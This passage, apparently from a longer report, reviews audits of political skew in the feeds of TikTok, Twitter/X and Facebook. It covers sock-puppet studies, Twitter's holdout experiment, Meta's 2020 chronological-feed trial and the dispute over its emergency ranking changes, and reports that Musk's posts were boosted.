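The paper says that the mechanism behind the skew "cannot be determined from our data". In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, published by Springer Nature Communities, the researchers wrote that their findings "don't tell us that TikTok deliberately put its thumb on the scale". They also became more careful about attributing cause between versions of the paper. The 2025 version reported a "Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm", whereas the version in *Nature* describes a skew in the recommendations.

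In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or see it banned. Trump had publicly opposed a ban, so ByteDance had reason to want him to win. But the first dummy accounts started six days after President Biden signed the law, so the audit has no data from before the law for comparison. From then until the election, the skew stayed roughly constant. A deliberate change during that period would probably have shown up as a jump, but the audit could not distinguish a change made before the end of April from no change.

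The same team's earlier work also makes intent a less plausible explanation. In 2023 it reported that YouTube's recommendations leaned left in the United States. Its dummy viewers there ranged from far left to far right, and the system drew them away from far-right videos more strongly than from far-left ones. Talal Rahwan, the corresponding author of the TikTok study, said in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that on YouTube it had been hard to separate the algorithm's influence from viewers' own choices. Together, the two results suggest that the team's methods do not always find a skew toward the same party. If a skew proved intent, Google would have been working for the left and ByteDance for the right. A simpler explanation is that each system reacted to its own mix of creators and viewers.

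### The suspicion that TikTok serves Beijing

Before the election, the usual accusation against TikTok was that it served the Chinese government. The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which has links to Rutgers University, tried to measure this by comparing the number of posts under hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (NCRI, 2023) found about two Instagram posts for each TikTok post on pop culture and general politics, roughly in line with the platforms' numbers of users. The ratio was more than ten to one for subjects sensitive in China, such as the Uyghurs and Tiananmen Square, and 37.7 to one for Tibet. NCRI concluded that there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content to suit Beijing.

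TikTok had used the same method itself, which weakened any objection it could make to it. In a letter of 13 November 2023, it compared its hashtags with Instagram's to rebut the charge that it was biased against Israel. A speaker at a Canadian parliamentary hearing, recorded on openparliament.ca, pointed this out when a witness called NCRI's study debunked.

The critics' objections apply to both uses. The Cato Institute accused NCRI of "remarkably basic errors", including ignoring the age difference between the two platforms' users. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* added that Instagram has existed for longer. NCRI's neutral hashtags correct for Instagram's longer history only if interest in every subject rose and fell at the same time. Hong Kong's mass protests of 2014, for example, prompted many Instagram posts years before TikTok reached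 the United States.

Where each platform is available also affects the comparison. India banned TikTok in 2020 but not Instagram, so a hashtag supporting Kashmiri separatists would be relatively scarce on Instagram even if neither company interfered. A ratio between two platforms also cannot show which platform is unusual. NCRI found large gaps, and its critics did not show that age and geography could account for all of them, but its method could not separate these causes from censorship.

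TikTok then disabled the search function that the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI) had used. In a later report, NCRI complained that this made its findings impossible to replicate. TikTok said that people had misused the function to draw inaccurate conclusions. The company could have disabled it to hide something or to stop bad studies. In either case, outsiders could no longer repeat the test with better controls.

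NCRI created new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube that posed as 16-year-old Americans, and searched for subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. NCRI's co-founder Joel Finkelstein, with Yanovsky and other colleagues, developed this into three studies, published in 2025 in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China*. TikTok's search results contained proportionally less criticism of the party than those of the other platforms, although TikTok users gave critical videos more likes and comments. This method improves on counting hashtags because it records what TikTok showed and checks one measure of demand. But it does not measure what people had uploaded, and travel vloggers and Chinese state media may post more on TikTok. These comparisons also use search results rather than the "For You" feed.

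The best evidence of intent came from leaked moderation guidelines, which the Guardian published in 2019. The guidelines required TikTok's moderators to censor subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn them. The documents establish that the company once had such a policy, which no comparison of hashtags could have done, but they don't show what its algorithm did in 2023.

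### How the courts treated the risk

When TikTok challenged the April 2024 law, the US government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to covertly manipulate what they saw. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. In December 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington still upheld the law on both grounds, reasoning that the government did not have to wait for the harm to happen.

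The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in *TikTok v. Garland*, on 17 January 2025, with no justice dissenting. It relied on the danger to users' data and held that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether fear of covert manipulation could justify a forced sale, and it did not find that manipulation had occurred. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court was right to leave the manipulation argument aside, because what some people call covert manipulation others would call editorial discretion.

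The courts never really tested the studies of hashtags and feeds. An auditor has to show what a system did, but the government argued from what ByteDance's owners and the Chinese state could do. Even a perfect audit that found TikTok's feed fair in 2024 would not have answered that argument, because China could have intervened the following year.

### The change of ownership in January 2026

The forced sale was supposed to remove suspicion that TikTok served a hidden agenda for Beijing, but after the mostly American investors took over, users began accusing it of working for Trump. Gavin Newsom asked California's Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok had broken state law, according to JURIST's *California governor announces investigation into TikTok over reports of content suppression* (2026).

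TikTok blamed a power failure, and said that one of the resulting faults made creators see zero views on videos that people had watched (Associated Press, *Censorship questions for TikTok*, 2026). This explanation was specific enough for outsiders to check. If it was right, zeros should also have appeared on videos that no censor would care about, and the counts should have recovered. Reason (2026) found both. Several National Football League posts had shown zero views, and so had a video by someone talking about being ill. Views later returned to normal on the league's videos and on those of Brian Krassenstein, who had claimed that TikTok was throttling him for his politics.

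The keyword comparison by Guinaudeau and colleagues, which covered more than 100,000 videos, supports the same conclusion. The weather also supports it. A severe winter storm was crossing the eastern United States when posting collapsed, and Good Authority notes that three of Oracle's data centres, in Ashburn, Virginia, were in its path.

Guinaudeau and colleagues could say much less about the complaint that "For You" feeds had suddenly become less political, because they could see how many views a video received but not who had been shown it. They asked users to donate their viewing data so they could investigate. They also warned that careless accusations do harm through what they called the "Suspect's Dividend", meaning that a company that people will accuse of helping the president anyway loses little by doing it.

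Auditing the feed will be harder after the algorithm is retrained. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, and the new American company is to retrain it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision, according to Michigan Public. Retraining could shift the feed's balance between the parties even if nobody intended it, so a later audit would need a record of the feed from before the change. The NYU team's record ends on 11 November 2024, when TikTok stepped up its bot detection and the dummy accounts could no longer collect data.

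## Two studies with the platforms' own data: Twitter and Meta

The researchers who audited TikTok's feed had to approximate real users with dummy accounts, because only the company could assign people to different rankings and record what each of them saw. Twitter had been running such an experiment since 2016, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran one for three months around the 2020 US election. Both companies let researchers publish the results. Twitter's study measured which political parties its ranking helped, while Meta's measured whether its ranking changed people's political attitudes.

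### Twitter's holdout group

In 2016 Twitter, now called X, stopped showing tweets in purely chronological order and began ranking them with machine learning. It kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts on the old timeline as a holdout group to measure the effects of the new one. By June 2020 this group contained 11.6 million accounts. Many were dormant, but nearly 2 million were active each day. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (December 2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues compared the holdout group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

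People in the holdout group saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The ranked timeline started with the tweets that Twitter's models predicted the user would like, retweet or reply to. It also included some tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets liked by someone they did follow. Twitter assigned users to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had much the same politics and habits, and the ranking was the likely source of any large difference in what they saw.

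The comparison could not detect bias in moderation. If Twitter's staff had removed or hidden one party's tweets, both groups would have lost them, and the gap between them would have stayed the same. This limitation is serious because American conservatives who accused Twitter of bias were often complaining about removals and bans.

### How the study measured amplification

The researchers counted a person as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They then took a set of tweets, such as everything a party's legislators had written, and counted the people in each group who saw at least one of them on a given day. Their formula for amplification is:

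Amplification = ( (R + 1) / (4H + 1) − 1 ) × 100%

R is the number of people with the ranked timeline who saw a tweet from the set, and H is the number in the holdout group who did. The 4 is there because the ranked group was four times as large, and the added 1s prevent division by zero.

Suppose that 1,000 people in the holdout group saw a party's tweets one day. If ranking made no difference, about 4,000 people in the ranked group would have seen them too. If 6,000 did, the calculation is:

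(6,001 / 4,001 − 1) × 100% ≈ 50%

A person with the ranked timeline was therefore 50% more likely to come across the party. A result of 100% would mean ranking doubled the party's reach, and a negative result would mean ranking reduced it.

The formula counts each person once, however many of a party's tweets they see, so a party's score can differ from the scores of its own politicians. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, and every politician might reach 100 people in the holdout group and 600 in the ranked group, an amplification of 50%. If no one in the holdout group sees both politicians from the same party, each party reaches 200 people there. Suppose the first party's politicians also reach separate audiences in the ranked group. That party then reaches 1,200 people, and its amplification is also 50%. But if ranking shows both of the second party's politicians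 to the same 600 people, that party's amplification is 600 / (4 × 200) − 1, or −25%.

### What Twitter found

Huszár and colleagues examined tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts between 1 April and 15 August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties they studied. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, it increased the main right-wing party's reach significantly more than the main left-wing party's. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Canada had the widest gap, with amplification of 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Leaving out leading figures in the British and Canadian governments and oppositions made little difference.

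Far-left and far-right parties, such as Germany's Die Linke and France's National Rally, generally had lower amplification than mainstream parties in the same country. Being in government did not consistently increase amplification, since the Conservatives were amplified more than their main rivals both in Britain, where they governed, and in Canada, where they were in opposition.

The researchers also analysed about 100 million tweets that linked to articles from news outlets with a large American audience. They used two organisations' ratings of the outlets' politics, and the results depended on which ratings they used. With ratings from AllSides, amplification was only marginally higher for the partisan right than for the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, amplification of the partisan left was notably low, at 10.5%. Amplification also varied among outlets with similar politics.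 Fox News was amplified more than other outlets in its category, while Breitbart was amplified less.

When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, they found no statistically significant association between party and amplification. They explain the difference from the headline result by the overlap between politicians' audiences, as in the example of the two imaginary parties. The study therefore shows that ranking widened the combined audience of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing parties, but not that it favoured the typical right-wing politician. However, within a single party, ranking raised some politicians' reach by as much as 400% and reduced that of others. With so much variation, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

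### Why the cause remained unknown

Twitter had randomly assigned readers to timelines, so the researchers could attribute the difference in reach to ranking. But this random assignment does not show that the ranking favored politicians because of their party. Conservative and Liberal politicians also differ in what they post, who follows them and how those followers respond, all of which affect a ranking that predicts likes and replies.

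Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that Twitter's machine learning ethics team could only theorise about the cause. One possibility was that right-wing politicians might have written tweets that drew more comments. Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, said the effect "wasn't intended to be a consequence of political affiliation". She was well placed to know how the system worked, but outsiders had only her statement to rely on.

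Independent research makes it more plausible that ranking by engagement produced the gap in Twitter's study. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's ranking with a time-ordered feed. The ranking favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among political tweets, it favoured angrier ones by three quarters of a standard deviation. As with Facebook's extra weight for emoji reactions, this could have helped whichever side's politicians wrote angrier tweets, though nobody has shown that it produced the gap.

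Amplification also depends on the reader's politics. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers and found that the system amplified messages from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants. A party's overall gain may therefore depend on how many of its sympathisers use Twitter and how active they are.

Part of the gap could come from the baseline. If 60% of people with the time-ordered timeline already saw a party's tweets each day, ranking could amplify the party by at most 67%, even if everyone with the ranked timeline saw its tweets. A party whose politicians tweeted constantly might get a low score for this reason alone.

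When Twitter announced the results in October 2021, it said amplification was a problem if the preferential treatment came from how the company had built the algorithm rather than from how people interacted with it. The two are hard to separate because engineers decide how much a predicted reply counts compared with a predicted like, and so which interactions matter. Twitter could have varied these weights for random groups of users and checked whether the gap between parties changed, a test no outsider could run.

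Huszár and colleagues were also cautious about the size of the effect. People in the holdout group saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had chosen to retweet, so ranking influenced what both groups saw. This probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had changed the system over the years.

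Despite these uncertainties, the study is good evidence against the suspicion that Twitter's ranking was secretly boosting the left in 2020, which should have produced the opposite pattern. A secret scheme to help the right remains possible, but it would have had to operate in six countries with different languages and different parties in power. The pattern seems more likely to come from a habit or audience that right-wing parties share.

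### Who could check Twitter's figures

Five of the study's six authors worked for Twitter during at least part of the research. The sixth, Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, was a paid consultant to the company. In a supplement to the paper, Huszár and colleagues write that Twitter's policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams had to approve it before submission to a journal. They say that no reviewer on these teams asked for changes and that, as far as they knew, Twitter had never refused to let its researchers publish a paper.

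Colleagues had influenced the work earlier in ways that improved it. The policy team objected to a focus on the United States and Britain alone, and several teams worried about relying on a single set of media ratings. The researchers had also written down their hypotheses in advance, which guards against picking convenient results afterwards. But they did not publish that document, so outsiders could not compare it with the paper.

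Twitter's willingness to publish this result adds less to the finding's credibility than publishing an embarrassing result usually would, because it embarrassed the company only in front of the left. Twitter could now tell Republicans who accused it of suppressing them that its algorithm helped the right more than the left.

Twitter offered aggregate data to researchers who asked for it and agreed not to pass it on. The files included party-level amplification figures and the daily audiences of 150 news outlets. Outsiders could use these to redraw the main charts and check how much the results varied, but not to recount who had seen which tweet. The files also left out amplification figures for individual politicians, so outsiders could not check the finding about individuals, which most complicated the main result.

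Twitter conceded in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* (2022) that the aggregate data had limited other researchers' ability to replicate the study. It announced a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it. Researchers would first repeat the analysis on synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). Twitter hoped to open the real data later under privacy protections.

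That November, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Gizmodo found tweets from about half a dozen members of the ethics team who said they had lost their jobs. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, posted a screenshot that appeared to show she could no longer open her work email. OpenMined still described the partnership as ongoing in *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*, and said it had led to a wider initiative with Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of New Zealand and the United States. But according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, the initiative's researchers carried out their audits at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The article does not mention Twitter. At Dailymotion, the researchers found that the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. OpenMined's method could evidently produce findings, but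 Twitter's figures on political parties still came from a count by its own staff.

### Meta's experiment with a time-ordered feed

Meta's critics suspected that its feeds were driving Americans apart because divisive posts keep people's attention. In 2020 the company began working with outside academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the presidential election. The best-known of these, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested what happened when people stopped using the ranked feed.

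The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around 40,000 people volunteered through invitations in their feeds, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others on the usual algorithm. Surveys then measured the volunteers' political knowledge and attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

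People with the time-ordered feed spent about half as much time on the platforms. On both, more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

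*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, reached a similar conclusion about exposure to people's own political side.

These results are strong evidence of what happens when a platform changes one person's feed for a few months, but they don't refute every accusation against the ranking. People with the time-ordered feed also used the platforms much less, so the experiment mixed the effect of a different order with the effect of less exposure. The volunteers had also already spent years with the old ranking, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that switching an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo the effects of switching it on.

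*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a broader objection, that randomised trials are poorly suited to effects that emerge from a whole society. Suppose Facebook's ranking had taught politicians and news outlets to write more angrily. People with the time-ordered feed would have read the same angry posts, followed the same campaign and talked to the same neighbours as everyone else, so comparing them with other users would miss most of the damage.

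The experiment also provides little evidence about a partisan agenda. A feed could give one party an advantage without making its users more polarized on average, and the published attitude results would look much the same.

### Independence by permission

Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over how to design the studies, interpret the data and present the conclusions. The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts, emails and governing documents. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

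Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model. In a commentary quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, he described the researchers' position as "independence by permission", which he said "is not independent at all".

The main problem was access. The academics had refused to become temporary Meta employees because they wanted no financial tie to the company, so they could not handle the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not explore the data on their own computers. Meta could block work that it thought would endanger users' privacy or break the law. It also refused to let the academics design new versions of the feed, which might have revealed more than switching off the existing ranking.

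Outsiders also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits that description, outside researchers wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He did see Meta's researchers freely offer advice on methods.

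The order of publication raised a similar doubt. Meta's researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. There was an innocent reason for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and appeal to leading journals. But it also meant that the first headlines from a project with 17 planned papers were mostly good news for Meta. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published more work from the project almost two years later.

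Meta then overstated the findings. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features did not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious person had claimed they did. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. He thought Clegg's framing would have little effect on journalists and activists, who already distrusted Meta, but might influence people who saw only a headline.

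### The dispute over emergency ranking changes

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the "usual algorithm" in the experiment had not been the usual one. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The critics pointed out that these changes altered the control condition partway through the experiment and that the original paper had not reported them.

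Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency changes from a separate dataset that Meta had shared with academics, which records how often people viewed links to news sites. After the election, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the time-ordered one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes might have caused a considerable part of that difference.

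For every 100 untrustworthy items in the time-ordered feed, an equally long algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy items in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown roughly 78 (59 / 0.76). The changes would then explain nearly half of the gap, and the normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy material than the time-ordered feed. But the experiment began 40 days before the election, so a 24% cut after election day would explain less of the gap.

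Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged other uncertainties. They rated news sites by their record of factual accuracy, while the original study had counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. Their study period did not exactly match the experiment's. A surge in election misinformation could also have affected the estimate.

Guess and colleagues could answer that their paper warned readers that a different comparison algorithm might have produced different results. That is a fair defence against the charge of overclaiming, but a general warning does not tell readers that the algorithm changed during the experiment. The change matters less directly for the null result on attitudes. Still, the emergency changes may have meant that the experiment tested a less inflammatory feed than Facebook's ordinary one.

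Two of the journal's editors responded to the criticism in an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors accepted that Meta's emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions.

No one in the dispute produced evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the danger of unrest after the election was reason enough to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a loophole that a less scrupulous company could use. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their plans before an experiment, so a company that knows when researchers are measuring its feed could improve the feed for those months and change it back afterwards.

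### What inside data added, and what it cost

The two companies could change the ranking for randomly chosen people and leave everything else the same, which no outsider had managed at this scale. The volunteer audit of Twitter, by contrast, had only 51 far-left participants, and its estimate of 22% amplification had an uncertainty range of 5% to 43%.

Nobody in either project had both independence and the raw data. Twitter's researchers could examine individual records because the company was paying them. Meta's academic partners avoided that conflict of interest, and so had to rely on company staff to run their analyses. Registered plans and shared code protect against academics who skew their results, but much less against a company that supplies incomplete data or omits a relevant fact about its system.

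Twitter's basic measurements are probably sound, because falsifying them would have required several researchers to risk their careers for a result that was awkward for the company with some audiences. Omission is the more realistic worry in both studies. Twitter's files left out the individual politicians, and Meta's paper left out the emergency changes. Critics discovered the effect of those changes only because Meta had shared another dataset, which it has not updated since 2022.

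The bigger drawback may be that such studies depend on a company wanting them. Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project with Talia Stroud, has since written with Jenny Allen about experiments that do not need a platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, their research centre at New York University, notes that testing a platform's effects on real users generally requires the platform's collaboration, "which rarely happens".

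## X under Elon Musk: experiments without permission and a criminal investigation

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump and spent heavily to get him elected, and many people came to suspect that X's feed was helping Trump too. Twitter's previous management had measured the political effects of its feed ranking and published the results. After Musk took over, the company restricted researchers' access to its data, so most later studies of the feed have been done without the company's help.

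### The 2023 field experiment

X offers each user two feeds. "For you" shows posts selected and ranked by an algorithm, including many from accounts the user doesn't follow. "Following" shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This choice let Gauthier and colleagues run an experiment without asking X. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used, and paid them to use one of the two feeds, picked at random, for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the surveys given before and after this period.

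Most of these people (76%) had already been using the algorithmic feed, and moving some of them to the chronological one had no significant effect on their political views. The other 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and moving some of them to the algorithmic one did have an effect. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

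| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching on have wide margins of error. The 4.7 points, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, to guard against chance findings among so many questions. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is small but unlikely to be chance. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Republicans and independents seem to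 have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from switching off the algorithm to the accounts people follow. Someone who discovers a conservative activist through the algorithm and follows them will keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also explain why Meta's experiment found no effect on attitudes, since its volunteers still followed the accounts they had chosen during years of algorithmic ranking.

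The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because it compared two different sets of people instead of switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such traits changed the results little, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that no survey recorded.

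Working without X also had drawbacks. The researchers could observe the feed setting of only some participants and relied on self-reports from the rest, 85% of whom said they had mostly or always complied. X could have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone. But X had no say over the design, analysis or publication, whereas Twitter and Meta had each kept some control over the studies of their own feeds.

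### What the ranking favoured

Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that X's ranking moved some people's opinions to the right. It doesn't show whether anyone intended this, but the posts offer some clues. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%, though they were about twice as common as conservative posts in both.

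Some of this tilt could come from rules unrelated to party. The algorithm cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half of their share, but liberal outlets started with much more, so they lost 4.8 percentage points and conservative ones only 1.8. A rule that demoted every news outlet, or every post with a link, would have had the same effect. Political activists gained on both sides, by 3.1 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. An order to promote conservative activists would probably not have helped liberal ones as much, although the conservatives' gain was larger in proportion to their smaller starting share.

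The tilt also predates Musk's ownership. Huszár and colleagues had found a similar one in 2020, and the 2023 experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. He may have inherited a system that favoured conservatives. But he could still have an agenda, because an owner who liked the existing tilt could preserve it without giving an order.

### Dummy accounts during the 2024 election

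By the autumn of 2024 Musk was campaigning openly for Trump, which gave him a much clearer motive. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) describes a sock-puppet audit that ran from 2 October to 19 November and collected 9.79 million posts. The audit used 120 dummy accounts in four groups of 30. One group followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, one followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, one followed a balanced mix, and one followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, shared or replied to anything, so differences in engagement could not affect what they saw.

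X showed the accounts that followed nobody more posts from right-leaning users than from left-leaning ones. Ye and colleagues ranked users by how often X showed their posts to these accounts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Among the 20 most prominent users, right-leaning ones received 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%. The rest went to users without a clear political side.

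The balanced accounts, however, saw a roughly even mix. If X had designed its feed to win votes for Trump, people who followed both parties would have been an obvious audience to target. Popularity may be a better explanation. To accounts that followed no one, the system probably showed whatever was drawing attention across the platform, and right-wing posts may have been drawing more of it. Ye and colleagues could not test this because they lacked a complete record of users' posts and likes. The accounts' randomly chosen interests, ages and locations could also have influenced what they saw.

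The left-leaning accounts saw some posts, including Musk's own, much less often than the balanced accounts did. A rule that pushed his posts equally into every feed would not have produced that difference, but a smaller boost on top of ordinary personalisation could have.

### The jump in July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a sudden change instead. They compared public engagement figures for Musk's posts with those for other prominent political accounts from January to late October 2024. Using a statistical test, they found that the trend changed abruptly in mid-July, around the day Musk endorsed Trump.

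| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk's posts | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

Musk made the endorsement on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post about the working paper, points out that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt. The shooting would have brought people to X for political news, and an endorsement from the platform's owner was also news. Eight days later, Joe Biden withdrew from the race. A surge of interest in politics could therefore have raised everyone's figures, and Musk's most of all, without any change to the ranking.

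Relative to the other accounts, Musk's views rose by about 52% (2.38 / 1.57), his retweets by 34% and his likes by 24%. This fits a boost somewhat better than a gain in admirers alone, which should have raised his likes as much as his views. A boost that showed his posts to people who cared less for them would produce a gap like this, but so would curiosity among people who disliked him and wanted to know what he was saying.

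Graham and Andrejevic's second comparison, between five Republican-aligned and five Democratic-aligned accounts, is weaker. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports that the Republican accounts gained an extra 952,300 views after the break, but that the parties did not differ significantly in retweets. The Republican accounts had also been getting more views before July. As Pixel Envy notes, the five Democrats were all politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's eldest son. Commentators make their living by attracting attention, so the two groups' views might have diverged in an election summer however X ranked posts.

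In 2024 the two researchers wrote that without inside access it was "impossible to know for sure" whether X was boosting its owner. In a 2026 article about the *Nature* experiment, Graham presented the same jump as part of a "picture of algorithmic bias on X", but added no evidence about what had caused the jump.

### What insiders said about Musk's own posts

Part of the suspicion about July 2024 came from February 2023, when people inside the company described an order to change the ranking. Musk had been complaining that his posts were reaching fewer people. Engineers had looked for signs that the algorithm was limiting his reach and found none, according to Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count*. When employees showed him a chart of falling Google searches for his name, he fired one of the engineers.

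Days later, on 12 February, Musk and Biden both tweeted support for the same team in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* describes what followed, drawing on interviews and internal documents. At 2:36 on Monday morning, a cousin of Musk's who worked at Twitter messaged the engineers about a "high urgency" problem with engagement. About 80 people joined the effort, and Musk's deputies warned them that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it. By the afternoon, the engineers had deployed code that multiplied the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempted him from the limits that stop one account from flooding the feed. They later lowered the multiplier but kept boosting his tweets.

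Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said his likes and views over six months, relative to his follower count, showed no abnormal boost. He also said that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. The reporters stood by their story.

Neither of Musk's arguments does much to weaken the claim that his posts were boosted. Platformer had reported that his reach was falling, so a boost could have restored it to its usual level without making the six-month figures look unusual. The bug could explain why people saw so many of his replies, but it should have made other people's replies more prominent too.

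Researchers happened to be recording Twitter feeds that month for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. From 11 to 27 February, they collected the first ten tweets that each participant would have seen in the ranked feed and in a chronological one. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* for 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179, a gain of 85. The next largest gain was 39 people. Biden's official account appeared in the chronological feeds of 74 people and the ranked feeds of 68.

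This is what one would expect if the insiders were right, but ordinary ranking can also favor popular accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues pooled the whole period, so their figures do not show whether Musk's reach jumped on 13 February, when the engineers reportedly deployed the code.

### From promoting the owner to helping the right

According to the insiders, Musk's undisclosed wish for an audience steered the feed. That is different from an order to help the Republicans, but Efstratiou and colleagues examined how it might lead the feed to help them.

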